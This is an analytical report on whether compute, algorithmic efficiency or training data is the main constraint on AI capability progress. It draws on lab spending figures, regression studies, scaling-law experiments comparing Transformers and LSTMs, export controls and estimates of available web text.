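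People who run AI companies know more about their own bottlenecks than outsiders do, and they are buying chips as fast as they can. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses OpenAI's disclosures to estimate that the company's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

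Anthropic started from less and may be growing faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, a competitor, up to $15 billion a year to rent one whole data centre and part of another.

These budgets are evidence of how much progress depends on compute, provided that each developer divides its research budget to get the most progress from it. The last dollar it spends on chips must then buy as much progress as the last dollar it spends on staff, since otherwise it would move the money. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of the budget then equals the percentage by which progress increases when that input grows by 1%. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models goes on researchers' pay. If the rest is all compute,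 developers are behaving as if 1% more compute brings about 0.67% more progress and 1% more staff brings about 0.33%.

So developers seem to think compute is the more important input. But the same argument makes it harder to call compute *the* bottleneck. A company that could buy any amount of compute at the going price would keep moving money from salaries to chips until neither was the obvious constraint, so its real limit would be money. Compute itself is the binding constraint only if there is some obstacle to buying more of it.

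Compute seems to have been in short supply in 2026. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by around 30% in the first months of the year, and attributes the shortage to OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that rents data centres from a competitor presumably couldn't get all the compute it wanted elsewhere. However, Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, and its new customers needed inference compute. A shortage of chips for serving customers limits revenue immediately, but it limits research only if the company takes chips away from its researchers.

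OpenAI's budget is better evidence that compute limits AI progress, because the company used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. But budgets show only what managers believe, and managers at all the leading companies read the same scaling papers, so their beliefs are not independent.

### Everything grew at once

The bigger difficulty is that real developers have increased their compute, staff and spending on data all at once. As with the invented laboratory, a chart can't show which of these inputs causes the gains.

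*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses growth rates of about 3.7-fold a year for research compute and 2.3-fold for research labour, or 1.3 and 0.85 in natural logs. Labour therefore grew by 0.65 log units for every log unit of compute. Suppose, as an extreme case, that ECI gains 10 points per log unit of labour and nothing from compute. A chart of ECI against compute over time would still rise by 10 × 0.65 = 6.5 points per log unit of compute, which is the slope in the growth accounting.

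Scaling experiments increased compute without adding researchers, and the models got better, so nobody believes that compute has no effect of its own. But those experiments measured loss, so they don't settle how much of the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is due to compute. Comparing models of different sizes within one family, such as Llama or Qwen, helps narrow this down, because the same team made them all with similar methods. Data is the hardest input to separate out. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of what developers spend on it, so a regression can't include it.

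Better statistics haven't settled whether researchers can make up for a lack of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model suggests that researchers can, but a second model, which accounts for frontier experiments getting bigger as the leading models do, suggests that they can't. Because the data cover only four companies whose inputs grew together, the answer depends on which assumption you make.

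*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most careful attempt to separate the effect of compute from other factors. It compares 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Its regression explains each score by the model's training compute, the period in which it came out, the company that made it, and a remainder specific to that model. Including the company keeps a well-staffed company's general advantage from counting as an effect of compute.

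Among all 809 models, compute explains only about a third of the differences in score. Two models that one company makes in the same period can differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they turn compute into performance. At the frontier, however, compute dominates. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5. Their decomposition attributes the change as follows:

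| Source | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the industry | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's advantage over Meta | +0.3 |
| Efficiency relative to the same company's other models (lower for GPT-4.5 than for Llama 2 70B) | −1.3 |
| Total (parts differ slightly through rounding) | +2.5 |

On these figures, extra compute would explain more than the entire improvement. But this result depends heavily on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI hasn't published. Mertens and colleagues use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A LessWrong post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, implies 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, around a tenth of that. The lower figure would reduce compute's contribution from 2.9 to 2.1.

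Compute's share also depends on the slope. Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds across all models, but only 0.47 among the 61 largest models from major developers. With the lower slope and the lower compute estimate, compute contributes 1.3 of the 2.5, or about half.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, and compute remained the largest source of gains at the frontier. Their main analysis excluded reasoning models like o3 because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. When they added ten of these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. So compute probably accounted for at least half of the gain at the frontier on this exam up to early 2025. Much of the progress since then has come from reasoning models.

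Controlling for a company's fixed advantage doesn't account for growth in its other inputs, either. If OpenAI's staff and data budget tripled between two models while its compute increased tenfold, the regression's estimate of the effect of compute can still include gains that came from the new staff and data. Separating these effects properly requires cases in which compute and the other inputs moved in different directions.

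### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, is one such case. OpenAI had previously increased training compute by around 100 times with each full generation of GPT. To stay on that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for the first stage of training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier. GPT-5 was still much better, scoring 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a gap equal to a year of progress at the frontier.

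The evidence doesn't support the explanation that scaling had stopped working and GPT-4.5 was a failure. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a newsletter article, fits a trend to eight Llama 3 models and finds that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicts for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 also gained about 13 ECI points over GPT-4, fairly close to the 15 expected from a tenfold increase in compute.

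But this is hard to reconcile with the growth accounting. GPT-4.5 came out two years after GPT-4, and two years of threefold efficiency growth should have added another 14 points, but they didn't appear. Perhaps many of the efficiency gains in those years came from new reasoning techniques, which OpenAI hadn't applied to GPT-4.5. If so, the accounting is wrong to assume that efficiency multiplies whatever compute a developer has. The developer has to get each technique to work on each new model, which takes time and effort.

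Epoch AI's explanation of GPT-5 relies on these reasoning techniques. Developers train a language model in two stages: pre-training, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text, and post-training, in which it learns to be useful, for instance by practising on problems with checkable answers. Until late 2024, pre-training typically used 100 times more compute than post-training. Reasoning techniques then made post-training so much more productive that a developer could cut pre-training roughly 10-fold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train now costs $20 million to pre-train and the same $2 million to post-train.

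OpenAI could have applied its new post-training techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got a better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. Post-training a larger model also takes more experiments, which use a lot of compute, and more high-quality training problems than OpenAI had.

GPT-5 is good evidence against one version of the compute claim. When methods are changing quickly, the compute in the final training run doesn't determine, even approximately, how capable the model is. A forecaster who had tracked only the size of the largest training runs would have expected GPT-5 to be worse than GPT-4.5.

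OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, which makes it weaker evidence against the claim that compute limits progress. There's also direct testimony that compute was scarce. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the compute they needed "was not available as part of one cluster", so OpenAI had to spread the training over several.

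But the claim that compute limits progress risks becoming impossible to refute. If a larger training run is taken as evidence that compute matters, and a smaller one as evidence that the company was short of compute for experiments, then no training run could count against the claim. Epoch AI also lists time and data among the things that held OpenAI back, and more chips wouldn't have directly supplied the missing training problems. The explanation is also an outsider's reconstruction of a decision that OpenAI hasn't explained.

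Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training compute was growing perhaps 10-fold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of the pre-training budget matches it in eight months, and further growth then requires a larger total budget. A good estimate of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, would test this prediction.

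### Chinese laboratories under export controls

Export controls come closer to changing only compute. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese laboratories can still hire researchers, read published papers and collect text from the web. If compute limits progress, these laboratories should fall behind, and their staff should say that chips are the problem.

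Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. This more or less answers the survey question that Cunningham and colleagues want to put to research managers, but Liang is only one manager and wasn't asked to compare chips with researchers or data.

The size of Chinese training runs fits what he said. *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two 2025 models, each used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. The post puts the gap at 70 to 140 times after allowing for differences in design.

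With the slope of 6.5, a laboratory with equally good methods but 100 times less compute should be 30 ECI points behind, or about two years. The real lag looks shorter. In May 2026, Epoch AI described open models like DeepSeek's as not too far behind in quality. In its review of 2025, it also suggested that frontier abilities are likely to become widely available in less than a year, through open models small enough to run on a personal computer. That estimate covers open models from every country, so it's only a rough guide to the Chinese ones.

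Data up to March 2025 doesn't show that scarcity forced Chinese researchers to find more efficient methods. In Mertens and colleagues' regression, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer. Their coefficients imply about 7 times for Alibaba's Qwen models and 10 times for OpenAI. These estimates are very uncertain, particularly OpenAI's, and the sample leaves out reasoning models like DeepSeek-R1, which may be where DeepSeek did best. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) finds that R1 beats older models trained with the same compute, but so do recent models from Microsoft and Mistral.

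A more likely reason for the short lag is that matching a result takes fewer resources than reaching it first. Once one company has shown that something works, others can copy the method or train on the leading model's output. Mertens and colleagues find that among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on their exam fell 50-fold in about two years. A laboratory with one-fiftieth of the leader's compute could therefore match the leader's old result about two years later without discovering anything special.

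This also limits what we can conclude from the Chinese case. If a follower stays close to the leader with a hundredth of the compute, then compute isn't the only route to a given level of ability, but the leader might still have needed far more compute to get there first. And if everyone had been under the same restrictions, there might have been no leader to copy.

The comparison also has practical problems. Chinese companies may own chips bought before the controls or rent them abroad, and it is hard to infer from a training run how many experiments came before it. Compute estimates for closed models are also poor. In a forum discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one reader noticed that the best open models appeared to use about ten times less compute than the best closed ones. The reply was that the gap probably had more to do with missing data on the closed models.

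### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their training for several weeks for safety reasons, although they had the chips to continue. Compute wasn't limiting the paused runs, so more accelerators wouldn't have sped them up. The pauses were too short and too partial to be much evidence about progress in general, because at 15 points a year the ECI rises by little more than a point a month, and developers can give idle chips to other projects. But forecasts that predict abilities from chips assume that developers will use the chips they have, and both companies chose not to use theirs for the paused training.

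## Do better algorithms replace compute or depend on it?

The growth accounting in the previous section attributed about 7 ECI points a year to better methods, whether or not compute grew. That is valid only if a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, is one of the biggest improvements in the field, and its advantage over older designs grows with compute.

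### Measuring what compute doesn't explain

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress as a residual, the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure technology, as the growth left over after counting inputs like labour and machines.

The usual baseline is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that covered hundreds of past models. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, or falls by a factor of just under 3 each year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite the study's total efficiency gain as 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, while the raw compute in training runs grew about 10 million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supplied about 38% of the growth in effective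 compute and raw compute the rest.

Most later estimates are higher. Ho collected them in February 2026 for Epoch AI's newsletter and added his own best guess:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× | Mostly pre-training |
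| MIRI, 2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× | Catching up with existing abilities, 2023 to 2025 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× | All training, including post-training |

Over three years, a rate of 3 a year compounds to 27-fold and a rate of 60 to more than 200,000-fold.

The highest figures are from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by MIRI, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. For each level of ability, the paper fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measures how fast the compute falls. The median slope is a 16-fold reduction a year, and an average using subjective weights is 60-fold. MIRI expects about 20-fold for the following year.

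This measures how quickly developers can catch up with what others have already done. Part of the saving comes from distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it imitated, using 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually don't count the larger model's compute, so the saving looks like algorithmic progress. If frontier developers had also gained 60-fold a year on top of fourfold growth in compute, the ECI should have risen by about 36 points a year, more than twice its actual rate.

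The other estimates differ partly in what they cover. The 2024 study left out post-training, which has produced many of the recent gains. The estimates also depend heavily on the statistical method. With the same benchmark data, Ho and colleagues' main method gives 6-fold a year, while two alternatives give 10-fold and 20-fold.

With few models to compare, a single pair can distort an estimate of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

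Fitting one formula to many models avoids such absurd results but needs stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, which he now says is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, an economist who has studied the same data problem, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the estimate.

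Ho still thinks "several times a year" is likely, because quite different approaches all support it. But he finds his own figure of tenfold a year hard to explain. It would mean that training became a million times more efficient between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, even though the two models aren't that different in design.

### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold total. They started with ablations, in which they replaced individual modern components of a Transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The model had 3.6 million parameters, about one twenty-thousandth as many as Chinchilla.

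| Modern choice | Older choice | Compute saved by the modern choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal values before each step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a method of adjusting the parameters | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
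| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Older schedules | Less than 1.05× |

None of these saves even half the compute, and they save less together than they seem to separately. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" by returning four components to roughly their 2017 versions. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33.

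They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text in order and carries a memory forward. LSTMs were the leading kind of language model before the Transformer. In this comparison, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

They suggest this is like putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might do worse there than in the original Model T, because the other parts weren't made for it. An experiment that swaps one part at a time would therefore exaggerate how much each new part improved the car. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. Their figures come from curves fitted to many runs, but in individual runs the modern Transformer's advantage over the retro one was 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

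The ablations leave most of the historical progress unexplained. Other researchers' estimates suggest gains of about 2-fold from mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each token, 3-fold from better datasets and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives 76-fold, about 1/290 of the 22,000-fold historical gain.

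### Methods that gain with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the missing progress depended on the size of the training run. They define a new method's advantage as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method uses C operations, the new one gets the same result with C/f(C). A method is scale-independent if f is constant and scale-dependent if f changes with compute. In the cases that matter here, f grows with compute.

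They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on web text, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

loss = 1.9 + k/Cᵃ

The constant k differs between designs. The exponent a, which measures how quickly extra compute reduces the loss, was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

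The small difference between these exponents has large effects. When a modern Transformer gets 10 times more compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times more, to match the improvement. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its compute. A Retro Transformer needs only 11 times more, so its disadvantage hardly grows. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute developers used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

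The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law which implied that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Under their rule, a developer with 10 times as much compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule of 2022, model size and text grow roughly equally. The two rules give similar results at about 10²⁰ FLOP but differ more as training runs get larger.

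Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the Chinchilla formula without training any models. They got a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. They used the constants printed in the 2022 paper, but with the corrected constants given earlier in this report, the gain at that size is about 2.4-fold. It's also unclear how many developers ever followed the Kaplan rule.

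Multiplying everything together at the 2023 level of compute, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Source | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed progress. Using the lower Chinchilla gain barely changes this share. The reconstruction falls short of the 2024 estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better data, other innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the gap.

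Progress was much slower for anyone training only small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP over the whole period, which is less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected from ten years of Moore's law.

### Progress without new ideas

A scale-dependent method can make algorithms appear to improve when nobody has changed them. In an example from Steve Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), developers adopt the Transformer in 2018 and then only make it bigger until 2025. If its advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold as the models grow, a residual measured against the LSTM will show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years.

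Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. The algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold. Extrapolating the 63% therefore doesn't justify assuming that anyone will find a way to beat today's models.

Byrnes concludes that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of how the 2024 study measured progress. He thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the correction to its scaling, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He counts longer context windows, better data and post-training separately, and agrees that they matter. He also says he isn't an expert and wrote the post quickly.

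A commenter on his post objected, with good reason, that the 2024 study's data after 2018 include many models of different sizes and release dates. If later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size, the statistics should in principle have shown no progress. The commenter admitted that newer models also tend to be larger, which makes the effects of size and release date hard to separate.

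The progress since GPT-2 is another reason to doubt that scale explains nearly everything. The compute needed to match GPT-2's loss has fallen 700-fold, as mentioned earlier. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain any of that drop. The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues studied would together cut compute by well under tenfold at that size, so most of the drop must come from things they didn't test.

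Byrnes tries to identify some of them using nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from software tuned to the hardware. He didn't check the split in detail, and it covers the dollar cost of matching GPT-2's test scores, so it may not apply to the 700-fold figure.

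Byrnes argues that tuning software to hardware can't sustain exponential progress, since a chip can't do more than 100% of the work it's capable of. Such tuning can also lead forecasters to count the same gain twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and falls to 40% because moving data between them takes longer. Its engineers then tune the software to get back to 60%. They might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but a forecaster who has already counted the extra chips at 60% shouldn't add it again. Byrnes guesses that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was counting something like this when he estimated algorithmic gains of about fourfold a year.

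### A long extrapolation from small models

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight GPUs. The largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and according to Epoch AI's review, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Extrapolating from there to the 2023 level of compute spans about five orders of magnitude.

A small error in the exponents makes a large difference over that distance. If the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured, and the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, a range that includes the 22,000-fold estimate. The finding that two changes account for most of the progress is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

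The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have done little similar work on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both designs in the same way, but acknowledge that a more thorough search might improve the LSTM's scaling. On the other hand, they trained on passages only 128 tokens long, so their experiments couldn't show any advantage the Transformer has with long documents.

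They also tested only a few of the innovations that developers use. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and other post-training methods. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the institute's work on the subject, describes reasoning models as an improvement as big as the Transformer on some benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues told Byrnes's readers that they consider these later methods important but were trying to explain the estimate for 2012 to 2023.

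The omissions could make scale dependence look smaller than it is, as well as larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives mixture-of-experts designs as an example. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that these designs give a constant twofold gain. One later study found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and another found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grew with compute, so neither supports treating it as constant.

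Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale too. A model learns from its successes, so it has to solve some problems before the training can help it, and small models may solve too few. But nobody has measured the gain from reinforcement learning at different model sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer. Some recent progress also fits the theory poorly. Ho points out that models improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more likely explanation.

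### Two formulas for ability

Cunningham and colleagues use two formulas to show what is at stake. In both, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The usual effective-compute formula multiplies them:

ability = A × T

Their alternative is a deliberately extreme form of scale dependence:

ability = min(A, T) × T

Here, "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Better algorithms help only until A equals T. Beyond that point, they have no effect until the developer has more compute. Starting with both at 10, the formulas give these results:

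| Change | A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Compute grows tenfold | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both grow tenfold | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The formulas disagree only when algorithms improve and compute doesn't. With compute fixed, a tenfold better algorithm makes the model ten times more capable under the product formula and no more capable under the minimum formula. When both inputs grow together, as they mostly have, the formulas give identical results, so a good fit to past data doesn't favour either one.

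The alternative formula also reproduces Byrnes's example. Suppose developers already have algorithms with A = 100 but compute of only 10, so ability is 100. If they then increase only compute, to 100, ability rises to 10,000. A researcher who calculates algorithmic quality by dividing ability by compute will find that it rose from 10 to 100, even though A is still 100.

Cunningham and colleagues say the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that A × T is wrong. This is fair for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, since the Transformer's advantage grew even within the range of the experiments, but it's less clear for progress as a whole, given how much the experiments left out. The alternative formula is also too extreme, because the Transformer needed several times less compute than the LSTM even in the smallest experiments, so some gains are available without more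 chips.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. The growth accounting used A × T when it attributed 7 ECI points a year to better methods. If part of that gain came from older methods benefiting from larger runs, progress with fixed training compute would be slower than 7 points a year.

Forethought used an earlier version of the results from Gundlach and colleagues to estimate how much faster algorithmic efficiency improves when compute grows. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, compared with about every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all the progress at fixed compute came from the switch to the Transformer, so the pace would be much slower without another change of that size.

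This matters for timeline models such as *GATE* and *AI 2027*, which Gundlach and colleagues name among the forecasts that assume training efficiency improves smoothly regardless of the level of compute. It also matters for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software without needing more chips.

### What research would find with fixed compute

Cunningham and colleagues offer a good reply to this pessimism about fixed compute, suggesting that developers may have found methods suited to large runs *because* their compute was growing. A laboratory that expects far more chips next year wants methods that use them well. It has little reason to look for methods that need more compute than it will have, and couldn't test them if it found them. If its compute stopped growing, it might look for ways to get more out of smaller runs, as university laboratories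 already do to some extent. In that case, the record of the past decade is weak evidence of what researchers would find with a fixed supply of chips.

Ho suspects that such methods are hard to find, since otherwise someone would probably have found them already. Developers have always had some reason to look for them, because any method that saves compute also saves money. They also test many ideas in small runs, which are cheaper, so methods that work well at small scale should be among the easiest to discover.

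Researchers find many methods that work only at small scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A laboratory preparing a huge training run will discard these methods. They would help someone limited to small runs, but they wouldn't help much if compute stopped growing at today's level, because the largest runs would still be huge.

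China's chip shortage is the closest thing to a real test of whether scarce compute leads to better algorithms. In the data up to March 2025, the shortage had not made DeepSeek unusually efficient. But that was a short period, and a worldwide freeze on compute would give every laboratory the same reason to shift its research toward efficiency.

Forethought argues that extrapolating from past algorithmic progress could overestimate or underestimate progress after compute stops growing. In its account, each level of compute makes a new pool of methods worth exploring. If past gains came mostly from reaching new pools, progress should slow once compute stops growing. But the pools may differ greatly in size, and nobody has a way to measure one before exploring it. Researchers working with a fixed 10³² FLOP per run might find many methods that are useless at 10²⁷, so freezing compute at 10³²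 could leave far more room for progress than freezing it today.

The answer also affects proposals to control AI by limiting training runs. One draft international agreement would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP, and it assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the cap after five years would match one of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. If algorithmic efficiency instead doubled every 13 months, the run would match one of only about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cap would therefore stay effective longer if better algorithms depend on scale, and the draft's controversial restrictions on research would be less necessary.

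The reverse policy, which lets training runs grow while trying to slow algorithmic progress, would be harder to carry out. Forethought imagines a world that had reached 2026 levels of compute without discovering the Transformer. Even a badly built Transformer might then be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM, so researchers would hardly need good judgement to notice the advantage.

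## Could training data run out first?

The scaling formula has a separate term for data, B/Dᵇ, which a larger model does not reduce. A developer with a fixed amount of text can keep buying chips and training bigger models, but the loss will never fall below E + B/Dᵇ.

The largest datasets that developers had disclosed by 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens. The table shows the loss above E, the part that more training can remove, for 15 trillion and 150 trillion tokens. It uses the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues.

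| Training compute | Loss above E, 15 trillion tokens | Loss above E, 150 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.064 | 0.086 |
| 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| Unlimited | 0.032 | 0.014 |

With the smallest compute budget, using all the extra text raises the loss, because training on more tokens leaves only enough compute for a model one-tenth the size. At 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the extra text makes no difference. Increasing compute a hundredfold from there removes only a quarter of the remaining loss with the smaller dataset, but more than half with the larger one. A developer with 150 trillion tokens and 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP gets a lower loss than a developer with 15 trillion tokens could get using all the world's chips.

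The size of the floor is uncertain. The Chinchilla experiments used at most 500 billion tokens, so these figures extrapolate at least 30-fold. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refitted the smaller Chinchilla runs and found a data exponent of 0.44 to 0.46 instead of 0.37. On those fits, the data term at 15 trillion tokens is 0.013 to 0.015, less than half the value in the table.

The harm from a text shortage would also grow gradually as the shortage worsened. If a developer has half the text that the best split calls for and trains a model twice as large instead, the corrected constants imply a result as bad as having enough text but 16% less compute. Having a quarter of the text is equivalent to losing about half the compute, and having a tenth is equivalent to losing more than 80%.

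### How much text there is

The standard estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?*, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published in 2022 and revised heavily in 2024. They multiply the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page. At 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they get a median of 510 trillion.

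| Source | Tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |
| Images, converted to text tokens | 300 trillion | Not estimated |
| Video, converted to text tokens | 1,350 trillion | Not estimated |

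Much of this text is junk. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly hurting performance. But they also multiply the supply by up to 5, because a developer can train on the same text several times. An accompanying article, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, puts the result at about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

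The supply of text grows by between 0% and 10% a year, while the datasets used for training had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate is that datasets will match the supply in 2028, in a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Developers who train smaller models on extra text, to make them cheap to run, would run out sooner. If they used 5 times as many tokens per parameter as the ratio that makes the best use of training compute, the text would run out in 2027. With 100 times as many, it would have run out in 2025.

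The first version of the paper predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. That forecast assumed about half of the good text came from books, papers and other curated sources, which gave only 10 trillion tokens. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated text, which raised the estimate 5-fold, and allowing for repetition raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. Researchers had learned to get more from a web that had changed little, and they may do so again before 2028.

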